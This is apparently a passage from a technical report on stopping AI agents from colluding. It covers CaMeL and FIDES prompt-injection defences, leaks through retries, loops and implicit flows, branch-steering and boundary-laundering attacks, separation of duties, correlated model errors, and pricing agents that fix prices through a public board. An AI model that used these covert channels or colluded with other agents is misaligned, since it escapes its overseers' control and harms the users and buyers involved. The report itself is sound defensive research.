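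In the code review example, a fixed program could give each change to a quarantined reviewer and accept only a yes-or-no verdict. Instructions hidden in the code could not make the reviewer use other tools, and the reviewer could not write back to the author.

The tags do not help with this. Every verdict depends on the author's change and so inherits the author's tag. A policy that rejected all values under the author's influence would reject every change, good or bad. The company must therefore exempt the verdict, the one value the colluding agents need.

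The policy could instead check for patterns over time, such as a reviewer that approves everything from one author. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local" and adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Such a rule would still have to distinguish approvals due to collusion from approvals due to good code, as a monitor does.

### What a typed program still lets through

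Declaring a type limits how much information a channel can carry only if the type allows few values. The document's name in the example has the type "text", and so would a summary of the notes. A 200-character text field can carry as much information as the reviewer's free-text comment in Section 1, even though the program declares the field's type.

A program can also reveal information through what it does. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three such side channels. If a secret number determines how many times a program repeats a web request, anyone with the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests. An error that occurs only for some values of a secret can reveal one bit, and so can the time a step takes. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest capping the number of repetitions, returning errors in the same form as results,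 and padding each step to its longest running time.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in the tracking itself. One uses a trick known since the 1970s, which works roughly like this:

```
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 10000: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email("m@example.com", "rich")
```

CaMeL tags a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret. If the balance is above 10,000, the third line changes `flag` and the interpreter tags it. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and never gets a tag. The interpreter lets the email through, and its arrival reveals that the balance is above 10,000. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, using a formal model, that tags that follow data but ignore the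 program's branches do not protect every plan.

A trustworthy planning model has no reason to write such a program, so this gap matters less for CaMeL's original purpose than it would for preventing collusion.

The other leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write a new one, but CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover this retry loop. Whether the policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. Leaking a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values, would take 14 attempts. Garby and colleagues add that CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but without a formal guarantee. Retries also give the quarantined model a way to reply to the planning model, since it could return a value likely to make the program fail.

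The interpreter also has nothing to tag when two copies of one model make matching choices because of their shared training. But CaMeL makes it easy to use different models in the two roles. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a smaller model for reading, mainly to save money and protect privacy. A company worried about collusion could choose a model from another developer.

### Tasks solved and attacks blocked

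AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, simulates office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, now an old model, with their own runs of an undefended agent.

| | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without attacks | 83.0% | 53.6% |
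| Tasks solved under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. It therefore had large drawbacks in ordinary use, but under attack it solved about as many tasks as the undefended agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the published ones.

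CaMeL solved fewer tasks in later reruns. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing design, reports that CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks and blocked all 629 attacks. CaMeL's code had to be adapted to the paper's test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it solved.

Garby and colleagues reran only the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and their results help explain why CaMeL fails some tasks. With its policies switched off, CaMeL solved 67% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it solved 37.5% with either model. A better model can write better programs, but some tasks require something the policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file that an attacker could have edited. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few tasks, but the drop is large enough to suggest that better models alone will not eliminate the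 failures caused by the policies.

The same tests show how much security comes from the split between the models. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the ordinary task would never use, so the fixed program alone should defeat it. Stopping the other 47 depends on the policies. One exception was a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model sometimes wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, so the file's contents again decided what the agent did. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

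A perfect score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a channel is closed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, a model that removes suspicious instructions from whatever the tools return. It stopped every attack too, and the agent still solved 74% of the ordinary tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) also found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of the test without any defence, although stronger attacks elsewhere have succeeded against every leading model. The better argument for CaMeL is that no sentence in the notes, however persuasive, can add a tool call to the program.

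### FIDES: labels on the agent's whole context

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but the model plans one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as influenced by untrusted data, and the policy may block those actions.

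| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | Once, before any data arrives | Before each tool call |
| What has a label | Each value in the program | Messages, tool calls, their arguments and results, and variables |
| Where the policy applies | In the interpreter, before each tool call | In the loop that runs the agent, before each tool call |
| What the planning model can learn from untrusted data | Nothing during the run | Whatever it opens, at the price of a less trusted context |
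| What its designers have proved | No theorem about the tracking | Secrets cannot pass through direct copying |

Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar entry if there is one. The planning model calls a quarantined model, which reads the emails and answers yes or no. The planning model reads only that answer and decides what to do next. FIDES can include an answer's type in the answer's label, ranking types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers up to free text. A policy can then let the agent act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text.

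This would suit the reviewer's verdict, since the company could write its exception as "one bit from the reviewer". But the labels do not record the total number of bits received. FIDES combines two labels by taking the less restrictive type, so a planning model that has opened 20 yes-or-no answers has the same label as one that has opened one, although it may have received 20 bits. To limit the total, the company would also have to count the answers.

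The proof for FIDES covers direct copying of secrets, but not timing or what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, the stricter property from the seL4 proof, impractical for agents because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

With GPT-4o and its policies on, FIDES solved between 41% and 59% of the tasks in each of the four parts of AgentDojo. The average, weighted by the number of tasks, was about 52%, compared with 82% for an agent without policies. This drop was close to CaMeL's. Only three attacks succeeded, and Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged them harmless. They had labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but in a real system nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use.

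A label also cannot show how a text affected a decision. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) traces influence through rewording, the agent's decisions, and memory that persists between sessions. Its system found more of these routes than a design modelled on FIDES. But it analyses records after a run, so it is a form of monitoring and cannot block a tool call.

### Ways to recover the lost tasks

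Comparisons with an undefended agent may make these designs look worse than they are. Kolluri and colleagues point out that agents in real products usually ask a person before doing anything consequential, while the benchmark lets the undefended agent act freely, so they count how many approvals an agent needs. Their version of FIDES gives the planning model the policies so that it can plan around them. It solved up to 9% more tasks without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

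In Garby and colleagues' design, the planning model instead marks which untrusted values the program may act on, and it does so before seeing any data. With GPT-5.2, their agent solved 75% of the banking tasks with its policies on, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Their interpreter also has a computer-checked proof that rules out leaks like the one through `rich`.

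The proof does not depend on the model's honesty as long as the program contains no such marks. If the program does contain them, the model that writes them decides which untrusted values pass the integrity check. This returns much of the control to one of the models the company worries might collude.

### Plans for a screen nobody has seen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen cannot easily plan in advance, because it does not know what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program with branches for the likely possibilities. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked.

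The branches allow an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many programs contain a step that closes a cookie notice if one is visible. An attacker can draw a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen then reports a cookie notice, and the program follows its instructions and clicks on the advertisement. A colluding model would not need the advertisement, because it could choose what the program does next at each branch the program reaches. Foerster and colleagues cross-check the model's reports with a second model and with the page's underlying code, but these checks give no guarantee and both have known weaknesses.

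### When one CaMeL agent calls another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses it correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gets data on job applicants from a database agent and has a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating and database agents treat the data as untrusted, so the instruction does not change their programs. But the coordinating agent then puts the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model reads the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The model then adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

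The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a written message and a set of variables. The message goes to the receiving agent's planning model and must not depend on anything a tool has returned. The variables carry all other data and keep their tags, and the planning model cannot read them.

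Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents solved 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected ones, and 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL solved another 3.2 points fewer, or 0.85 with the strongest models. These tests used no security policies, so the results exclude the part of the loss that Garby and colleagues found does not depend on the model.

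*SafeFlow* (2026) instead reconstructs how information travelled between agents before it allows a risky action. It uses language models for part of the reconstruction, so its decisions can vary between runs.

Multi-CaMeL leaves open the channel that matters most for collusion, which is free text from one planning model to another. The interpreter checks only that this text does not depend on tool results. Two planning models could use it to agree on a plan, although only the calling agent can propose one, because the reply comes back in a variable. Data can also influence which message the program sends. If the program contains eight alternative messages and a tool result selects one, the choice reveals up to log₂(8) = 3 bits about that result to the receiving model.

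Multi-CaMeL also requires a strict hierarchy. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, direct contact between equals and repeated two-way exchanges to future work. The company could fit its review into a hierarchy by having a coordinating agent call the author and the reviewer in turn. The reviewer's comments would then reach the author as a variable, and the author's planning model would have to decide how to revise the code without reading the comments.

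## Splitting authority over one transaction: separation of duties

Typed messages and hidden bids limit what the parties can tell each other, but the reviewer can still put a bad change into the product with a single approval. Accountants divide this kind of power through separation of duties, under which the person who orders a payment may not also approve it or enter it in the books. An employee who wants to pay an invented supplier then has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

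### Clark and Wilson's procedures and users

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson turned this office practice into rules that a computer can enforce. Military systems of the time mainly controlled who could read secrets, whereas a business worries more about somebody falsifying its accounts. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only by running procedures that somebody has certified to leave valid data valid. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data.

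Suppose a company buys a laptop for $1,200.

| User | Procedure | Records it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Create order | Orders |
| Ben | Record delivery | Deliveries |
| Carla | Approve payment | Payments |

The payment procedure pays an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery record. If Ana invents a supplier, she can create an order and send a false invoice, but she cannot record a delivery, so the procedure does not pay. She also cannot open the delivery records in a text editor, because no combination on the list allows it.

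Under the model, the person who certifies the procedures and edits the list also may not run the procedures. This stops them from granting themselves the right to record deliveries and then using it. Somebody has to certify that the list separates the right duties, since the software cannot identify which combinations are dangerous.

A fixed list can be stricter than necessary. Under dynamic separation of duties, Ben may both order and approve purchases, but never the same one. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and concluded that it separated duties sensibly even though it did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. The dynamic version would suit a software company whose agents all write and review code, since the company only has to stop each agent from reviewing its own changes.

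### The Chinese Wall

Separation can also apply to what people know. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models the rules for financial analysts, who may not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor. The system groups competing companies into classes. A user who has opened one company's files may not open those of any other company in the same class.

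In their example, the system holds files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of them first. If she opens Oil Company-A's files, she may still open the bank's, but the system blocks her from opening Oil Company-B's. If she had started with Oil Company-B's files, it would block her from opening Oil Company-A's instead.

Two analysts could still get around this together. Suppose one can read Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and the other can read Oil Company-B and Bank-A. The first copies Oil Company-A's plans into the bank's files, and the second reads them there. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash forbid users to write to one company's files if they can read another company's confidential information.

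Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that, under the model, each user ends up able to write to only one object, and only early on. The reading rule also requires at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class. Even that many may not be enough, because if every analyst chooses Oil Company-A, nobody is left to work on Oil Company-B.

In the code review example, the company could put the author's notes on a change and the reviewer's hidden tests in the same class. An agent that had read the tests could then never see the author's notes, and the writing rule would stop it from passing the tests on through a common notebook. The company would have to decide whose reading history to track. Brewer and Nash apply their rule to people rather than programs, because otherwise one person could open two competing companies' files by using a separate program for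 each. Similarly, if each agent had its own history, a coordinating agent could have one helper read the notes and another read the tests, then combine what they found.

### Losses from frauds by one person and by several

Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duties fails if employees collude. Ana needs only Ben's help to steal the $1,200. He records a delivery that never arrived, the three records match, and Carla approves the payment in good faith.

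The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

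ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls more easily. That fits the theory, but large schemes may also need more people, and some kinds of fraud involve a partner by nature. More than one person took part in 62% of the corruption cases, a category that includes bribery. Many partners were also outside the organisation and so not bound by its division of duties. Vendors made up 29% of the other participants and customers 11%.

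The survey includes only frauds that somebody detected. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and a case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey omits colluders whose schemes were never detected and people who gave up because they could not find an accomplice. It therefore cannot show how often separation of duties prevents fraud.

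### Random assignment, rotation and forced leave

Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that colluders cannot count on working together. Suppose the software company has 20 reviewers and 4 of them would collude with the author. If the author picks its reviewer, it can always pick one of the four. Random assignment reduces its chance to 4/20, or 20%. If the company requires approval from two random reviewers, the chance that both are colluders is

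4/20 × 3/19 ≈ 3.2%.

Random assignment would also have stopped the saboteurs in Section 2's simulated code reviews from favouring each other as reviewers. But it protects the company only if most reviewers are honest. If all 20 run on one model and that model tends to collude, they may all be colluders, which would raise both chances to 100%.

Rotation moves people between jobs, and forced leave makes them hand their work to somebody else for a while. Both are useful against frauds that need constant upkeep. For example, a clerk who steals one customer's payment can hide the theft by crediting the next customer's payment to the first account, but then has to cover the second account with a later payment, and so on. A replacement who doesn't know about the scheme will soon find an account that doesn't balance.

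In ACFE's survey, organisations with job rotation or mandatory holidays had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without, and found the fraud after 8 months instead of 12. They probably had other good controls too, which may explain part of the difference. Only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had such a policy, compared with 32% of larger ones, perhaps because a small business may have nobody else who can do the job.

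Replacing an AI reviewer is much easier. The company can swap in a different model for a random week and discard the old reviewer's notebook, along with any agreement recorded there. But a flaw in the code needs no upkeep, so it stays in the product after the reviewer is gone. To catch it, the replacement must also recheck changes the old reviewer approved.

### How many faulty machines a group can tolerate

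Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a group of computers must agree on a decision even though some are faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) allows a faulty machine to do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines and cooperating with other faulty ones. It proves that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* faulty ones, unless the machines can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge.

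Three machines are not enough to reach a reliable decision if one of them lies. Suppose machine A tells B "pay", and C tells B that A said "don't pay". B cannot tell whether A gave two different orders or C is misreporting the order. Adding a fourth machine, D, solves the problem. If A is honest and C lies, B receives "pay" from A and D and "don't pay" from C, and follows the majority. If A lies, B, C and D honestly pass on what A told them, so all three have the same set of reports and make the same decision.

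If the company has three reviewers and requires two approvals, one dishonest reviewer can neither get a bad change approved nor block a good one, provided that the other two judge correctly. The company doesn't need a fourth reviewer, because ordinary software can count the votes and show everyone the same result.

In both cases the designer has to assume a maximum number of faulty parties. Seven machines tolerate two faults, but if all seven run the same program, one bug can make them all fail on the same input. An obvious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have different people write the programs in the hope that they make different mistakes.

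### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that hope. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

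Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been only about 126 tests on which two or more failed.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed all of those too. If their failures had been independent, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures. Comparing their answers would have exposed version 8's errors only when the two gave different wrong answers.

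About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one order the points could be in. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

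The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved one problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail, which is a difficulty for both sides. The question matters again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with writing many versions of one program now that language models have made it cheap enough.

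### What a second checker adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, both miss the same change with probability

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a type of bug that neither recognises. These make up 5% of all faulty changes, and both reviewers miss every one of them. Each reviewer also misses about 5% for reasons of its own, so the joint rate is roughly

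0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0525, or about 5.2%.

Out of 1,000 faulty changes, about 52 would reach the product instead of 10. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help, since 0.05 + 0.05³ is still slightly over 5%. If the company instead replaced one of the two with a reviewer different enough to cut the common share from half to a tenth, the joint rate would fall to 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8%, much lower than with three similar reviewers.

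### How often language models make the same mistakes

When one copy of a model writes code and another copy reviews it, the two are likely to share many blind spots. Recent measurements suggest that using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

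The developer's name is a poor guide to how different two models are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The researchers also used some models to grade others, which is close to what a reviewer does. A grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

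Those models are now old, but a study of newer ones also found shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Their score for a pair of models has a maximum of 1, and is 0 if the two give the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts, given each model's error rate and how tempting the wrong answers are.

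They also measured how different the models were by compressing pairs of their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. The average score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help predict the score, which was about 0.14 whether the meanings were close or far apart. A company could choose a reviewer using the compression test, which doesn't require access to the models' internals. However, Tieman and Markou have not tested whether teams chosen this way are more reliable, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

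Majority voting can make the problem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the correct answer.

This suggests letting any reviewer block a change, instead of following the majority. The drawback is false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers independently rejected 5% of good changes, the group would block about 54% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The figure would be lower if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, but a person would probably still have to settle many disputes.

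All three studies measured honest mistakes on questions with fixed answers. They do not show how often models miss the same problems in code review, and models can make the same mistakes without any inclination to collude. Copies of one model might also deliberately make matching choices without any contact, and the company may be unable to distinguish those choices from honest mistakes. Research on AI oversight examines more generally how reliably one model can check another.

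### Rules for agents that approve code

Industry guidance has started to apply separation of duties to AI agents. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, part of a voluntary framework for financial firms, calls for segregation of duties across workflows with several agents. It also recommends separate memory, credentials and service accounts for each type of agent, and a list of which types may communicate. It does not require the agents to run on different models, so a firm could follow all of this guidance with an author and a reviewer that are copies of one model.

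An outside company's agent might make a more independent reviewer, but the software company would have less control over it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that several organisations run under common rules. In the second kind, no single organisation can control the whole system, and conflicting incentives can cause new failures.

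The company can also rely less on the reviewer's judgement. In the example, both agents gain by skipping a slow security check. Following Clark and Wilson, the company could have a separate service run the check and record the result, and make the approval procedure require a record that matches the exact version of the code. Neither agent would have permission to write the record, so they could not skip the check even if they ran on the same model and had already agreed to. This protects only against flaws the check can detect, and it delays every change by the time the check takes.

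## Pricing software after private channels are removed

A company can hide most of an author's work from the reviewer, because both work for the company. Competing sellers are harder to separate, because each has to show its prices to buyers, and rivals can see those prices too. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents kept their prices aligned through a public list after losing every direct channel.

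### From a private channel to a public board

The agents played a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and set their prices at the same time in each round. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the buyers. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 for an item, and 100 buyers will pay up to $13. If all three charge $13, each earns $100. If one charges $12.99, it gets all 100 buyers and earns $299. The others then have a reason to go even lower, so competition in a single round should push the price to within a penny of $10.

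Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

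Anthropic also ran the game without direct communication between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone do not prove it, since competition in this game also drives every seller to the same price. The evidence for collusion depends on how far the price stayed above cost, and Anthropic's brief account gives no price levels. It also omits the number of runs and any comparison with agents that could not see the board. The account shows that the agents could match each other's prices exactly using only the public board, but not how much buyers gained when the private channel was removed.

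Anthropic links the result to how similar its agents are, since agents that act alike may stop competing. Similarity can also hurt the agents. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They all settled on the same strategy, then defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

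### When a high price can last

The agents on the public board could not discuss a deal, but they could see immediately when another agent undercut them. A standard result about repeated games is that quick detection can help sustain collusion, because the others can retaliate before the undercutting agent gains much.

Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of π in each round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. If everyone keeps the price high forever, each seller's profits are worth

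π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = π / (*n*(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts the others by a penny gets almost the whole of π in every round until they notice. If they notice after *k* rounds and then sell at cost for good, the cheater earns nothing more. Its profits are worth

π + δπ + … + δᵏ⁻¹π = π(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ).

The high price lasts if staying is worth at least as much as cheating. Cancelling π and 1 − δ from both sides leaves 1/*n* ≥ 1 − δᵏ, or

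δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table shows the lowest value of δ that satisfies this condition.

| Sellers | Others notice after one round | Others notice after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

If δ is 0.8, keeping the high price is worth 100 / (1 − 0.8) = $500 to each of the three sellers, who earn $100 a round. Cheating is worth about $300 if the others notice after one round, so it does not pay. If they take four rounds to notice, cheating is worth about $886, and the high price should collapse.

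A public board keeps *k* at one. The sellers need no private channel to enforce a high price. They only need a way to settle on one, and copying prices from the board may be enough. But meeting the condition does not mean they will reach a high price. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* connects pricing agents with the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including competitive pricing.

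The condition also shows why a narrower message format may not help. Prices from $10.00 to $19.99 have 1,000 possible values, so a seller could hide a code in the pennies, as bidders did in the spectrum auctions. Allowing only whole dollars would prevent that, but everyone could still see a price cut. Whole-dollar prices would also make cheating less profitable, because a seller that undercuts $13 would have to charge $12 and would earn $200 instead of $299. The threshold for three sellers would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, which makes collusion easier.

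### What delay and hiding can achieve

Publishing prices late, or hiding them, increases *k*. Whether this prevents collusion depends on how much the sellers value future profit, and companies can be very patient. If a company discounts future profit only because of a 10% annual interest rate, a one-year delay gives δᵏ = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That is well above the 0.67 that three sellers need to keep the price high. By this calculation, even 11 sellers could do it.

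The delay must therefore be long in calendar time, because four rounds last only four hours for software that changes its prices hourly. Delay works better against sellers that look only a few rounds ahead or expect the market to end soon. How far ahead an AI agent looks and how long it expects the market to last depend on its instructions and training, which the marketplace operator usually does not control.

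Hiding prices from rivals has other limits. In the Bertrand game, a seller whose sales fall to zero knows that a rival has undercut it, so hiding prices delays detection only if sales also fluctuate for other reasons. Buyers still need to see prices, so a rival can learn them by posing as a buyer.

Regulators have sometimes removed information that buyers did not need. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements. The European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. Customers lost little, since they could not rely on those announcements and could still see actual prices.

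Adding a seller also raises the threshold, from 0.67 to 0.75 when a fourth joins three. In Idowu and colleagues' example, three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth entered in 2012. All three then launched cheap brands to protect their market share. An extra AI seller might have less effect if it runs on the same model as the others and is just as ready to follow their prices.

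None of this would help with the author and the reviewer, who have no reason to cheat on each other.

### Earlier experiments with pricing algorithms

Economists found similar behaviour in much simpler programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to the high price.

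In the main simulations, two sellers gained about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. This fits the repeated-game condition, since each added seller makes cheating more tempting.

Later work suggested that poor learning can also cause such high prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learned only from the prices they had charged with programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned. Even when the programs gave no weight to future profit, the first kind could end up close to the monopoly price, while the second kind priced competitively. A program that ignores future profit has no reason to fear a price war, so the threat of one did not keep these prices high. Delaying information about rivals would not necessarily lower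 them.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents running on GPT-4, now an old model. Their instructions did not mention collusion, but the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed the prices considerably, so a company could encourage high prices without intending to. Ghaemi puts prices in this and related work at 15% to 25% above the competitive level.

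Ghaemi's survey also covers experiments in which language models divided a market instead of matching prices. Agents given simple instructions to maximise profit specialised in different products and charged high prices for them. They kept to their own products for hundreds of periods without communicating. A rule about how sellers publish prices might do little to prevent this, because an agent only has to notice which products its rivals have left to it.

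Studies differ on how many sellers can sustain collusion. According to Ghaemi, collusion between language-model sellers is very stable with two, weaker with three or four, and hard to sustain with five or more. Anthropic reports collusion in games with up to eight sellers. Newer models may be better at colluding, but the games also differed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Ghaemi also argues that memory makes tacit collusion easier, because an agent that remembers past price wars can conclude that it should never go below a certain price. Erasing its memory between rounds might prevent this, but if the board also lists old prices, the agent can read the history again. An agent without memory would also be worse at judging demand.

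### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace can make cheating on a cartel more profitable without hiding prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) analyses rules that show buyers the cheaper sellers more prominently, both in theory and in simulations with Q-learning programs. In theory, such rules could help buyers a great deal, even against very patient sellers. In the simulations, the platform sometimes also had to consider past prices and favour sellers that had cut theirs.

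The repeated-game condition helps explain why past prices matter. Normally a price cut attracts extra buyers only until rivals respond. Suppose the platform sends a price cutter all the buyers for four rounds, even if rivals match its price at once. The price cutter then earns as much as if nobody had noticed for four rounds, and the threshold for collusion among three sellers rises from 0.67 to 0.90. Buyers can still see every price. But they may miss an equally cheap offer that suits them better, and the platform has to treat sellers unequally. The platform also has to want lower prices, and it may not if it earns a commission on each sale.

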